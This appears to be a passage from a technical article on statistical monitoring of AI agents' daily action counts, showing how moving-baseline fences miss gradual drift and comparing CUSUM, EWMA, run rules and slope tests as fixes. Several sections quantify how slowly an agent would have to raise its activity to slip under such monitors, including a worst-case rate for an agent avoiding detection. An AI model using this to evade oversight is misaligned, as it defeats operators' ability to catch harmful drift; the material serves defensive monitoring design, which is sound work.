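Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated factory control charts that continuously updated their limits. Each chart started with 5 or 200 samples of five measurements and added every sample it didn't flag, up to about 2,000. At each step the process had a small chance of shifting, and it stayed shifted until the chart raised an alarm.

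Leaving out flagged samples worked very well with large shifts, comparable to the agent's lookups rising from 40 to about 62. A standard chart caught 93% of the shifted samples and afterwards averaged 371 samples between false alarms, the same as a chart built from 2,000 clean samples. With small shifts, comparable to a rise from 40 to about 46, the chart caught less than 2% of the shifted samples and added the rest to its baseline. The average then fell to 208 samples between false alarms for charts that started with 200 samples, and to 143 for charts that started with five. If the operator could trace each alarm to its cause and remove the earlier bad samples too, the average returned to about 370.

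The good result for large shifts depends on someone repairing the process after each alarm. Flagging a lasting jump in an agent's lookups doesn't end it, and the simulations don't cover jumps that continue after an alarm.

Another fix is to update the limits only after a long enough run of new values looks normal, which Huberts, Goedhart and Does (2022) studied in *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning*. Even so, with one recommended setting and 50 starting values, more than 60% of standard charts updated their limits with shifted data before they flagged a shift of half a standard deviation. These contaminated updates sometimes improved detection, because limits based on 50 values are so uncertain that extra data help even when slightly biased. For charts with 500 or more starting values, Huberts and colleagues suggest considering whether to update at all.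 An agent with daily counts would need 16 months to reach 500 values, so a new agent's operator has a good reason to keep adding days at first.

These repairs don't help if the monitor never flags the change. If the agent's average moves from 40 to 45 lookups, about 95% of the new days fall inside the fences and enter the window like any others. Days from a steady rise enter the window the same way.

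### Amazon's advice to update continually

Published advice on monitoring agents seeks the advantages of both fixed and moving baselines. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data for each agent to form a baseline, then keeping it "updated continually as normal behavior evolves". It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment "will eventually flag every day as anomalous". The same page promises early detection of "gradual shifts like a slowly rising escalation rate", meaning the agent hands more and more cases to people.

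The two aims conflict because a monitor can detect a slow rise only by comparing today with a time before much of the rise, and updating the baseline discards the data from that time. If the escalation rate creeps up over three months, a one-month window compares each day with a month in which the rate was already rising. Drift that continues will eventually cross a fixed threshold, whereas a moving threshold can rise along with the drift and never be crossed. AWS says that fixed thresholds miss gradual drift, but this is true only if the drift stops short of the threshold.

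AWS suggests weekly rolling windows for agents whose developers are still changing them, and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. If "weekly" means seven days of history, boxplot fences would widen to include the jump from 40 to 60 by the third day (calculated), and this would happen on the agents most likely to change. Amazon's own anomaly detection tool uses machine learning instead of quartiles, so its timing will differ, but any band that is regularly refitted to recent data requires a choice about how much old data to drop. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate change and catch all adversarial drift.

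An operator can run both baselines on the same series instead of choosing one, though this will produce some extra false alarms. A day that both sets of fences flag is probably an isolated event or the start of a jump, so the operator should start with that day's log. If only the fixed fences flag several days in a row, the agent has probably been at its new level for a week or more, and the operator should look for the cause in the logs from before the moving fences stopped flagging days.

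## Gradual change and why a moving fence misses it

A moving fence usually flags a large jump for about a week before the new counts fill enough of the window to hide it. A steady rise is harder to catch because each day's count enters the window and raises the next day's fence. Once the rise has lasted as long as the window, the fence stays above the agent's average count, however fast that average climbs, and a day's count exceeds the fence only occasionally, through ordinary variation. Figures below without a named source are calculations and, unless otherwise stated, use the standard example, with independent days and normal noise of 5 lookups.

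### A steady rise without noise

Suppose a count rises by b every day, with no noise at all, and the operator computes the fences from the previous W days. Because the counts only go up, sorting them from lowest to highest leaves them in date order. The highest quarter of the window is therefore its most recent quarter, so Q3 is roughly the count from W/4 days ago and Q1 is the count from 3W/4 days ago:

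Q3 = today's count − bW/4

Q1 = today's count − 3bW/4

IQR = Q3 − Q1 = bW/2

The upper fence is Q3 + 1.5 × IQR, which gives

upper fence = today's count − bW/4 + 3bW/4 = today's count + bW/2

So the upper fence is above today's count by half of what the series gains in one window. A steeper rise widens this gap, so no steady rise can cross the fence. By the same argument, no steady fall can cross the lower fence.

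Suppose the support agent makes 40 lookups one day and one more each day after that. Four weeks later it makes 68, and the 28-day window holds the counts from 40 to 67. Q1 is 46.5, Q3 is 60.5 and the IQR is 14, so the upper fence is 81.5. The agent's lookups have grown by 70%, but today's count is still 13.5 below the fence. (The formula gives 14; the difference arises because the window ends with yesterday's count.) If the agent added ten lookups a day instead, it would reach 320 in four weeks, and the fence would be 135 above that.

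For any other multiplier k, the upper fence is today's count + (k − 0.5) × bW/2, so a steady rise goes unflagged whenever k is more than 0.5. An operator could catch the rise by setting k below 0.5, but that would also flag at least 18% of an unchanged agent's days.

Lengthening the window only delays the problem. A longer window keeps the days from before the rise for longer, but the gap also grows in proportion to W. One of the adaptive methods that Li and Gautam tested runs windows of 50, 100 and 500 values side by side, using the short ones to catch bursts and the long ones to catch slow changes. However, a rise that has filled the 500-value window has also filled the other two.

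Moving limits set three standard deviations from the mean would miss a gradual rise too. The upper limit would stay 0.37bW above today's count, somewhat closer than the boxplot's 0.5bW. Both rules use the spread of values in the window to measure ordinary variation, and the rise itself increases that spread.

*Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart* (Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues, 2026) builds on a factory chart whose limits follow a weighted average of past values. The newest value has weight λ, and older values count progressively less. Whether this chart catches a steady rise can depend on how it estimates spread, which sets the width of the limits. If values rise by b each day, the average trails today's value by b/λ. When the width is fixed, a steep enough rise will cross the limits. With λ = 0.2 and limits at three standard deviations, the rise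 must be just over three lookups a day. But the chart can also re-estimate the width from recent prediction errors. In a steady rise without noise, every error is b/λ, so the limits widen to three times b/λ and the rise never crosses them.

### Adding ordinary variation

Real counts vary from day to day, so some will cross the fence by chance during a rise. How often this happens depends on the size of the rise relative to the noise:

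r = bW/σ

This is the total rise within one window, in standard deviations. If q is half the window's IQR, also in standard deviations, the upper fence is q + 1.5 × 2q = 4q above the centre of the window. Today's average is r/2 above that centre. The chance of an upper flag is therefore

1 − Φ(4q − r/2)

When r = 0, q is 0.6745 and the chance is 0.35%, half of the 0.7% false-alarm rate for both fences together. For other values of r, a computer can find q from the spread of a straight line plus normal noise.

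The formula assumes exact quartiles, but quartiles from a 28-day window are noisier. The last column of the table adjusts for this using the earlier approximation for short histories. Its values depend somewhat on how the quartiles are calculated.

| Daily rise | Rise in four weeks | r | Daily chance of an upper flag, exact quartiles | Daily chance of an upper flag, 28-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
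| None | 0 | 0 | 0.35% | about 1% |
| 0.25 lookups | 7 | 1.4 | 1.3% | about 3% |
| 0.5 lookups | 14 | 2.8 | 1.5% | about 5% |
| 1 lookup | 28 | 5.6 | 0.2% | about 2% |
| 2 lookups | 56 | 11.2 | almost 0% | under 0.1% |

With exact quartiles, the chance is 1.0% at r = 1, peaks at about 1.6% near r = 2.3, then falls to 0.3% at r = 5 and almost zero at r = 10. A slow rise lifts today's average above the centre of the window but barely widens the spread. At r = 1, the average is 0.5σ above the centre, while the fence has moved out by only 0.1σ. In a steeper rise, the spread widens enough to push the fence out faster than the average climbs. At r = 10, the average is 5σ above the centre and the fence is 10σ above it.

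The peak of 1.6% is the same for every combination of rise, noise and window length, because the flag rate depends only on r. Even an operator who tunes the window to a particular rise therefore gets at most about one upper flag every two months, apart from extra flags caused by noisy quartiles.

An occasional flag of this kind doesn't show that the agent has changed, because an unchanged agent produces flags too. With a 28-day window and both fences, an unchanged agent triggers a flag on about 2.2% of days. An agent that makes one more lookup each day than the day before triggers one on about 2% of days. The operator would see no more flags than usual, even though the agent's daily lookups would rise by 28 every four weeks.

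For an agent trying to avoid detection, a rise of half a lookup a day is close to the worst case, yet it produces only about 17 flags a year, compared with eight for an unchanged agent. Nearly all 17 would be above the upper fence, whereas an unchanged agent's flags split evenly between the two fences. An operator who kept a tally might eventually notice the imbalance, but after a year the agent would be making more than 220 lookups a day instead of 40. The log for any one flagged day wouldn't help much, since that day would look only slightly busier than the days around it.

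### The first weeks of a rise

The results so far apply when the whole window falls within the rise. When a rise begins after a stable period, most of the window at first holds older, lower counts, so the monitor has a better chance of detecting the rise. The next table shows the agent that adds one lookup a day after a long period at an average of 40. As in the tables for jumps, the quartiles are those of a very long sample with the same mix of days.

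| Day of the rise | Average lookups | Moving upper fence | Chance of a flag, moving fence | Chance of a flag, fixed fence at 53.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 47 | 54.9 | 6% | 10% |
| 12 | 52 | 58.7 | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 60 | 70.9 | 1.5% | 90% |
| 28 | 68 | 82.3 | 0.2% | almost 100% |

The moving fence is most likely to produce a flag around day 12, and by day 20 the chance is nearly zero. Over the four weeks it produces about one flag on average, compared with about 15 for the fixed fence, and roughly one time in three it produces none.

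That single flag matters because it may be the only one the operator gets, but it's easy to dismiss. It comes when the average has risen by about 12 lookups, it looks like a single odd day, and the next day's count will probably be back inside the fence. An operator who closes the case because the count has returned to normal will do so just as the monitor stops detecting the change.

A gradual change that starts more steeply gives a stronger signal, because a rise of several standard deviations within a few days is hard to tell from a jump. The signal also ends sooner, because the rising counts widen the fences faster.

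### Percentage growth

Some series grow by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. If a shop's customer base grows 5% every week, its agent gets 5% more tickets each week, so the daily increase gets larger as the total does. Such a series can cross a moving fence, but only if it grows extremely fast.

Suppose the count grows by a factor of R within one window, again without noise. The count from a quarter of a window ago is today's count divided by R^(1/4), and the count from three quarters of a window ago is today's count divided by R^(3/4). Today's count is therefore above the upper fence only if

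2.5/R^(1/4) − 1.5/R^(3/4) < 1

which requires R to be more than about 23. In a 28-day window the threshold is closer to 17, because the newest day in the window is already a day old. That is growth of nearly 11% a day. An agent growing by 5% a day would go from 40 lookups to 157 in four weeks, and its upper fence would be at about 190.

A steady percentage fall never crosses the lower fence, however fast it is. Missing a fall could matter more than missing growth if the series counts a precaution. If a support agent checked customers' identities 5% less often each day, it would go from 40 checks a day to fewer than ten in four weeks, and the fence would flag the fall only by chance.

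A log scale suits some skewed histories, but it removes the exception for very fast growth. Constant percentage growth is a straight line on a log scale, so the earlier result for straight lines applies and the values never cross the fence, however fast they grow.

### Moving limits in commercial monitoring tools

Moving limits are common in commercial monitoring software, and some manuals acknowledge the weakness. Microsoft's cloud monitoring service has "dynamic thresholds", which learn a normal range for each measurement. According to Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds*, the service calculates the limits from the last ten days of data and is good at detecting large deviations, but "slow behavior changes probably won't trigger an alert". The current version adds that Microsoft designed the thresholds not to adapt to an outage as though it were the new normal. This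 protects against a sudden failure, but the manual still includes the warning about slow changes.

Datadog, another monitoring company, describes its "Basic" algorithm as a lagging rolling quantile that adjusts quickly to changing conditions but doesn't account for longer trends. It recommends the algorithm for measurements without a repeating pattern. An agent's daily count may well fit that description once the operator removes the weekly cycle.

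Dynatrace's *Auto-adaptive thresholds for anomaly detection* describes the commercial method closest to a moving boxplot fence. The software sets a separate limit for each server or other monitored item and recalculates it every day from the previous seven days of minute-by-minute measurements. The limit is the 99th percentile plus n times the IQR, where the customer chooses n.

When a value rises steadily without noise, the 99th percentile is almost equal to the latest value, and the IQR equals 3.5 days of increase. With n = 1, each new limit is therefore about 3.4 days of increase above the current value. The value rises by only one day of increase before the software sets the next limit, so it never reaches the limit.

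Dynatrace presents this adaptation as an advantage, and it probably is one in Dynatrace's own example, where a disk's write times increase because the disk has more work to do. A static limit of 20 milliseconds would then raise many false alarms.

*From Noise to Signal*, a 2026 paper on detecting anomalies in security logs, describes the same problem when discussing the statistical baselines in two monitoring tools, Wazuh and OpenSearch. It says that such methods work well for abrupt deviations but may lose sensitivity when odd behaviour persists, because that behaviour becomes part of the baseline. The paper treats this as a known limitation and doesn't measure how much sensitivity the tools lose. Slow change can also be deliberate, as in the simulations by Helm and colleagues.

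### The same rise against a fixed baseline

A fixed fence eventually catches a rise that continues, but it may take weeks. Suppose the agent's average rises by a quarter of a lookup (0.05σ) a day. If the fences were computed from a very long stable history, the operator has an even chance of seeing the first alarm by about day 25, when the average is a little over 46. By day 60 the average has reached 55, and the monitor flags 62% of days at that level. With the moving fence, the share of days flagged would settle between 1% and 3%.

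Published figures for factory charts support this calculation. Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, compared several charts on a process whose average moves in a straight line. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, reprints their average run lengths alongside software that recalculates them. For the simplest chart, with fixed limits at 3.07 standard deviations, the results include these:

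| Rise per period | Equivalent in the example | Average periods to the first alarm | Average rise by then (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010σ | 0.05 lookups a day | 96 | 5 lookups |
| 0.056σ | 0.28 lookups a day | 29 | 8 lookups |
| 0.100σ | 0.5 lookups a day | 19 | 10 lookups |
| 0.237σ | 1.2 lookups a day | 10 | 12 lookups |

At 0.05σ, the published figures imply an average of about 32 periods. The same calculation for fences at k = 1.5 gives about 25 periods. The seven-period difference is roughly how long the mean takes to climb from the narrower limit to the wider one.

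A slower rise takes longer to trigger an alarm but has had less effect by then. Detecting the slowest rise in the table is partly luck, since these limits also raise a false alarm about every 465 periods when nothing has changed. Even so, a month is a long time if the agent is reading records it shouldn't, and a fixed fence used alone detects small drifts slowly. Methods that add up small excesses over time, or compare today with a baseline from further back, can detect them sooner.

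Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, tested whether detectors with fixed baselines catch gradual change in four simulated robots. Each robot had a model that predicted its next sensor readings, and the detectors monitored the prediction error. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an error to the robot's velocity readings and increased it by a fixed amount at each of the remaining 700 steps. As the rate of drift increased, the share of runs that triggered an alarm rose from near 0% to near 100% within a narrow range of rates. This threshold appeared with all three kinds of detector and all three sizes of prediction model, although its position varied.

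Hong describes drift below the threshold as absorbed into normal variation. But the detectors compared each error with a fixed baseline from before the drift, so some of the slower drifts may have needed more than 700 steps to become visible. A moving boxplot fence, by contrast, hides a steep rise better than a gentle one, and extra time makes no difference once the window is full.

The experiments also show that a detector that is sound in principle can still raise its alarm too late. One robot, a single-legged hopper, was so unstable that at one moderate rate of drift it fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had raised an alarm. The slowest detectors needed around 50 steps of data. Similarly, an agent's drift could cause harm while its counts are still inside the fixed fences.

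All of Hong's detectors also missed an error that swung evenly up and down every 100 steps, even at the largest size tested. Hong attributes this to the prediction error, which did not show the swings. A moving fence would miss a slow swing in an agent's counts because the fences would be too far out. If the window covers one full cycle, the fences are 2.8 times as far from the centre as the peaks (calculated, assuming no noise).

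### Change in the extremes

Some gradual changes don't move the quartiles at all. A boxplot's fences depend only on Q1 and Q3, so the most extreme tenth of an agent's actions could become far more extreme without moving the fences.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains a clear example. The company measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was fairly stable too. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It has declined somewhat since mid-January.

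Fences computed from these turn lengths would hardly have moved. If the upper fence was below the 99th percentile, which is likely for data this skewed, the share of turns outside it would also have been stable. The rule would have flagged the longest turns in both September and January, but the number of flags would not have shown that these turns had nearly doubled in length.

The rise was also smooth. Anthropic points out that if better models were the only cause, the figure should have jumped with each release. It suggests that experienced users were coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product itself was improving. It suggests that the later decline occurred because the user base, which doubled between January and mid-February, had become more varied, and because people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

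These figures cover everyone who used Claude Code interactively, so they don't show that any single agent changed in this way. Anthropic says it would expect the median to stay stable in a fast-growing product, because new users tend to give the agent less freedom. Long-standing users' turns could therefore have been getting longer while new users' short turns held the overall median down.

Other measures in the study also changed gradually. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those with around 750. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A company would probably welcome that trend but would also want to know that its staff were intervening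 about 40% less often. If the fall was steady, a moving fence would have dropped with it and missed the change.

The support agent could have a similar problem. Suppose one ticket in a thousand leads it to read 25 records instead of one. At 40 tickets a day, this happens about every 25 days and brings that day's total to about 64 records, which is usually above the upper fence of 53.5. If the number of records read for each of these tickets gradually grows to 45, the total on those days rises to about 84. The monitor still raises a flag about every 25 days, so an operator who only counts flags would see no difference.

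Charting the extremes as their own series, such as the longest turn each week or the most records read for any one ticket, makes gradual change visible. But a moving fence on that series can still miss the change because the fence rises with the data. If Claude Code's 99.9th percentile turn length had risen in a straight line from 25 to 45 minutes over 100 days, it would have gained 5.6 minutes in each 28-day window. Without noise, the upper fence would have stayed nearly three minutes above it throughout.

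## Methods that detect gradual change

A moving fence misses a steady rise because the earlier counts used to set it are rising too. An operator can detect such a rise by comparing today with older days, or by adding up small excesses until they amount to strong evidence. Most of the methods below come from factory quality control. Figures without a named source are calculated for the standard example, an agent whose daily lookup counts are independent, with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation (σ) of 5.

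### Leaving a gap between the window and today

A lagged baseline is a moving window of W days that ends L days before today. If counts rise by b a day without noise, the fence is lower than an ordinary moving fence by L days of increase:

upper fence = today's count + bW/2 − bL

Today's count is therefore above the fence only if L is more than half of W.

In the earlier example of an agent that adds one lookup a day, the upper fence was 81.5 when the count reached 68. With a 14-day gap, the count to compare with that fence is 82, which is barely over it, and with a 28-day gap it is 96. Ordinary variation makes a longer gap necessary for slow rises, as the daily chance of an upper flag shows:

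| Daily rise | No gap | 14-day gap | 28-day gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 lookups | 1.3% | 6% | 21% |
| 0.5 lookups | 1.5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 lookup | 0.2% | 44% | almost 100% |

These rates apply once the rise has filled both the window and the gap. During the first L days of a rise, the window contains only days from before the rise began, so the lagged fence works as well as a fixed one.

The method is easy to add to an existing boxplot monitor, but a 28-day window with a 28-day gap needs eight weeks of history before it can start checking. It also misses most slow increases. If the agent's lookup count rises by one every 20 days, the lagged fence flags only about 1% of days, however long the rise continues.

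### Cumulative sums

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each day is above a fixed reference. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each day the operator computes

z = (today's count − 40) / 5

C = max(0, C + z − 0.5)

C starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when C goes above a threshold, here 4. Subtracting the allowance of 0.5 pulls the total back towards zero while the agent behaves normally. A second total, which uses −z in place of z, detects falls.

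The table follows eight invented days after the agent's average has risen to about 45. (The last column shows the moving average described in the next part.)

| Day | Lookups | z | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 40.8 |
| 2 | 48 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 41 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 42.0 |
| 4 | 47 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 43.0 |
| 5 | 49 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| 6 | 43 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 44.0 |
| 7 | 46 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 44.4 |
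| 8 | 48 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 45.1 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 7, although no count has come near the boxplot fence at 53.5. Its running total can also be used to estimate when the change started and what the new mean is. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university course slides (Bourazas, 2026), estimates the start as the first day after the total was last at zero, which here is day 1. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* estimates the new mean by adding the allowance and the total's average daily gain to the old mean. On day 7 that gives 40 + 2.5 + 5 × 4.1/7, or 45.4 lookups.

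The allowance should be half the shift the operator most wants to catch, measured in standard deviations. According to Bourazas, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate detects a shift of that size faster on average. The usual choice of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. Once the allowance is chosen, the threshold determines the false-alarm rate.

Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts* reprints average run lengths that Lucas and Crosier published in 1982 for an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4. The next table compares them with calculated figures for a fixed boxplot fence at k = 1.5.

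| New average | Fixed fence, average days to an alarm | CUSUM, average days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no change) | 143 | 168 |
| 42.5 | 68 | 26.6 |
| 45 | 22 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 55 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The CUSUM catches small shifts much faster than the fence and raises slightly fewer false alarms. With its threshold lowered to about 3.84, it would match the fence's false-alarm rate and detect a shift to 45 lookups sooner, after about 8.0 days. The fence is faster only for large jumps. Bourazas shows that this is because a fixed limit is a CUSUM with a threshold of zero and an allowance equal to the limit, so it is best at detecting shifts of twice the limit, which for a boxplot fence would be a jump of 27 lookups. Factories often run both kinds of chart together, and an agent's operator can do the same if a false alarm about every 11 weeks is acceptable.

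The CUSUM's main weakness is that any error in the reference also accumulates. A mean estimated from 28 past days is typically wrong by about 0.9 lookups. This error acts like a small permanent shift and reduces the average time between false alarms from 168 days to about 100.

It also lacks the boxplot's resistance to extreme values. One day with 400 lookups would raise the total to at least 71.5, and the total would then take more than four months to fall below the threshold at half a point a day. Capping z at 3 solves this because a single day can then add at most 2.5, and the ordinary fence will still flag the extreme day.

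### Exponentially weighted moving averages

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives the newest count a weight of λ and shrinks the weight of every older count by the same proportion each day:

E = λ × today's count + (1 − λ) × yesterday's E

It starts at the reference mean. The long-run limits are

40 ± m × 5 × √(λ / (2 − λ))

where m is a multiplier that sets the false-alarm rate. With λ = 0.2 and m = 2.938, the limits are 35.1 and 44.9 lookups. In the eight-day example the EWMA goes above 44.9 on day 8.

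Unlike limits that follow a weighted average, these stay around 40, so the average of a continuing rise will eventually cross them.

This version performs almost exactly like a CUSUM. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares it with a CUSUM with a threshold of 5, and both average 465 values between false alarms. After a shift of one standard deviation, both take an average of 10.4 values to raise an alarm. Fixed limits at three standard deviations take an average of 43.9 values and give a false alarm every 370 values on average. A larger λ makes the EWMA behave more like a fence. At λ = 0.4, it takes an average of 12.7 values to detect a shift of one standard deviation. For a shift of three standard deviations, it takes 1.95, about the same as the fixed limits.

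An extreme day also distorts the EWMA, though for less time. A day with 400 lookups would raise it to 112 and keep it above its limit for another 12 days. The operator can cap the counts here too.

Like boxplot fences, the limits should be wider when there is little past data. The textbook chapter uses a method by Gandy and Kvaløy that repeatedly resamples the past data to find how much wider they should be. With 100 past values, m rises from 2.938 to 3.384, which gives 90% confidence of at least 465 values between false alarms. In the standard example, this raises the upper limit only from 44.9 to 45.6, so detection is barely slower.

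### Run rules

Run rules add patterns to a chart with fixed limits. The monitor raises an alarm if one value falls outside three standard deviations or a chosen pattern appears. Knoth gives three common patterns, all on the same side of the mean: two of three values beyond two standard deviations, four of five beyond one, or eight in a row. For the support agent, the patterns above the mean are two of three days above 50 lookups, four of five above 45, or eight in a row above 40. The eight-day example meets the second and third patterns on day 8.

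These rules need no running total and are easy to explain to the people who receive the alarms, but each one adds false alarms. According to Champ and Woodall (1987), adding the two-of-three rule to three-standard-deviation limits cuts the average time between false alarms from 370 values to 225. Adding the four-of-five rule instead cuts it to 166, and adding the eight-in-a-row rule instead cuts it to 153. The four-of-five chart can be compared fairly with the CUSUM above, which averages one false alarm every 168 values. After a shift of one standard deviation, the four-of-five chart takes an average of 12.7 values to raise an alarm, and the CUSUM takes 8.4.

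Adding run rules to a CUSUM doesn't help. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) corrected the alarm limits of published charts that combine the two, and found that an ordinary CUSUM with an allowance of 0.4933 beat all of them.

### How quickly these charts detect a steady rise

The figures so far are for a sudden, lasting shift. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, by Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, covers a steady rise. It supplied the earlier figures for fixed limits and also covers run rules and the EWMA. Knoth reprints the run-rule results and, in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, the EWMA results. All the charts have the same false-alarm rate, so the waits below are directly comparable. The ten-in-a-row rule is a longer version of the eight-in-a-row rule, and the EWMA has λ = 0.133.

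| Rise per day | Fixed limits | Two of three | Four of five | Ten in a row | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 lookups (0.010σ) | 96 | 84 | 73 | 75 | 54 |
| 0.28 lookups (0.056σ) | 29 | 26 | 23 | 25 | 18 |
| 0.5 lookups (0.100σ) | 19 | 17 | 15 | 17 | 13 |
| 1.2 lookups (0.237σ) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

When the agent's average increases by 0.28 lookups a day, the EWMA triggers an alarm once the average is up by about five lookups, compared with eight for the fixed limits. The EWMA's advantage is largest for the slowest increases.

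The choice between a CUSUM and an EWMA makes little difference to detection speed. In *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts*, Zou, Liu and Wang (2009) compared one-sided versions that each gave a false alarm about every 1,730 values. To detect a rise of 0.05σ per value, three CUSUMs took between 21.6 and 22.7 values and three EWMAs took between 21.1 and 22.6. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reprints an earlier calculation by Gan, which gives 21.4 values for a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25 and a threshold of 8.

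The settings matter more when the rise is very slow. Gan's 1991 study compared EWMAs set to give a false alarm every 500 values. When the rise was 0.01σ per value, detection took 82 values at λ = 0.676 and 53 at λ = 0.047. When the rise was 1σ per value, it took 4.1 values at λ = 0.676 and 5.3 at λ = 0.047. An operator worried about slow drift should therefore choose a small λ, or a small allowance in a CUSUM, and use the boxplot fence to detect sudden changes.

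### Is it the fixed reference or the running total that helps?

Unlike a moving fence, a CUSUM keeps its reference fixed and adds up the amounts by which successive values exceed it. When a metric keeps rising, most of the improvement in detection comes from the fixed reference.

Suppose the agent's average rises by 0.05σ, or a quarter of a lookup, each day. Without noise, z first exceeds the allowance on day 11. The CUSUM grows by 0.05 that day, 0.10 the next, 0.15 the day after and so on, and first exceeds 4 on day 23. A fixed fence has a 50% chance of raising an alarm by about day 25. With noise, the CUSUM tends to raise an alarm somewhat sooner than day 23, because chance excesses add to the total. In the study by Aerne and colleagues, the EWMA detected a rise of similar speed in about a third less time than fixed limits did. But once the rise has filled the moving fence's window, that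 fence flags only 1% to 3% of days.

However, a CUSUM can partly make up for a moving reference by accumulating small excesses. In the same steady rise, today's average is 0.7σ above the mean of the previous 28 days. That excess is too small to cross a fence, but a CUSUM adds it up from day to day. If the operator recomputed the CUSUM's mean from the last 28 days and kept σ fixed, the CUSUM would raise an alarm about every two weeks during the rise, compared with roughly every three months for an unchanged agent.

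Comparing against a moving mean detects a rise only if it is fast enough. If lookups rose by 0.05 a day, today's average would be only 0.15σ above the moving mean, well under the allowance, and alarms would be only slightly more frequent than usual. With a fixed reference, any continuing rise eventually exceeds the allowance.

A fixed reference can also hide a problem if it is out of date. Tveten and Stakkeland (2025) describe this in *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift*, where they monitored the difference between ship motors' actual and predicted temperatures. After maintenance changed the cooling, one motor ran about seven degrees below its prediction. It could then overheat by that amount before its temperature exceeded the prediction, a problem they call "blinding". Likewise, if a software fix reduces the agent's lookups from 40 to 30 a day, a monitor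 that still uses 40 as its reference won't raise an alarm when they gradually rise back to 40.

### Fitting a slope

Another approach is to estimate the rise itself. The operator fits a straight line to the last n days by least squares and divides its slope by the slope's standard error, which for independent days is

σ × √(12 / (n × (n² − 1)))

With a 28-day window, the slope's standard error is 0.117 lookups a day, so an alarm set at three standard errors requires a slope of 0.35. If an agent's average rises by half a lookup a day, its estimated slope has a 90% chance of exceeding that threshold on any given day. If the average rises by a quarter of a lookup a day, the chance of an alarm is 19% with a 28-day window but over 99% with a 56-day window, because doubling the window makes the estimate almost three times as precise.

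A slope test can detect a steady rise even with a moving window, because it measures the trend inside the window. It can't detect a change after the counts have leveled off for long enough. If the agent goes from 40 to 55 lookups and stays there, the slope returns to zero within a month. A sudden jump also produces a slope while it is inside the window, so an alarm doesn't prove that the change was gradual.

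Ordinary least squares is a reasonable default for estimating a trend. Cho and Hyeong Lee (2002), in *Comparison of Linear Trend on Control Charts*, used simulations to compare three methods and found that least squares generally performed well. They recommended an EWMA method for data with heavy tails and found the CUSUM method the most sensitive to outliers.

The slope test above ignores what the operator knows about the agent's normal level. A more powerful version assumes that the agent stayed at its reference level until some unknown day and has risen in a straight line since. For each possible starting day s, it calculates

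score = Σ (i − s) × zᵢ / √(Σ (i − s)²)

where the sums run over the days i after s, and it raises an alarm if the largest score passes a threshold. Later days count for more because the rise should have gone further by then. Zou and colleagues compared a chart built on this idea with four others and found it the best overall for linear drift when false alarms are very rare. It takes more computing than a CUSUM, but for one count a day that is negligible.

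### Charts that learn their reference as they run

A new agent has no history from which to set a reference. A self-starting chart instead compares each new count with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier counts, then includes the new count in later comparisons. It adjusts each comparison for the number of days so far, so monitoring can begin within the first week.

The drawback is that the reference also includes days after a change. Suppose the agent has 28 normal days and then jumps from 40 to 45 lookups. The new level is one standard deviation above the reference at first, but only half a standard deviation above it after another 28 days, because half the history now comes from after the jump. That gap equals the CUSUM's allowance, so if a self-starting CUSUM hasn't raised an alarm within about four weeks, it may never raise one.

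If the agent has been drifting since its first day, the chart's baseline contains no normal behaviour. Without noise, each new count in a steady rise is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of the earlier ones, no matter how steep the rise is or how long it has lasted. Fences or three-standard-deviation limits would never flag such a rise, although a CUSUM would. With noise, new counts in a slow rise are at first much less than 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Someone therefore still needs to check the agent's early logs by hand.

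Charts of prediction errors also become less able to detect a lasting change as the predictions adjust to it. *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (Tang, 2011) calls this "forecast recovery". In one of Tang's models, the effect of a lasting shift on the errors almost disappears after 50 periods. In another, the effect immediately falls to 10% of the shift and stays there.

Skipping the predictions isn't safe either if an agent's busy days tend to follow one another. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 values gives one every 38 when neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.5.

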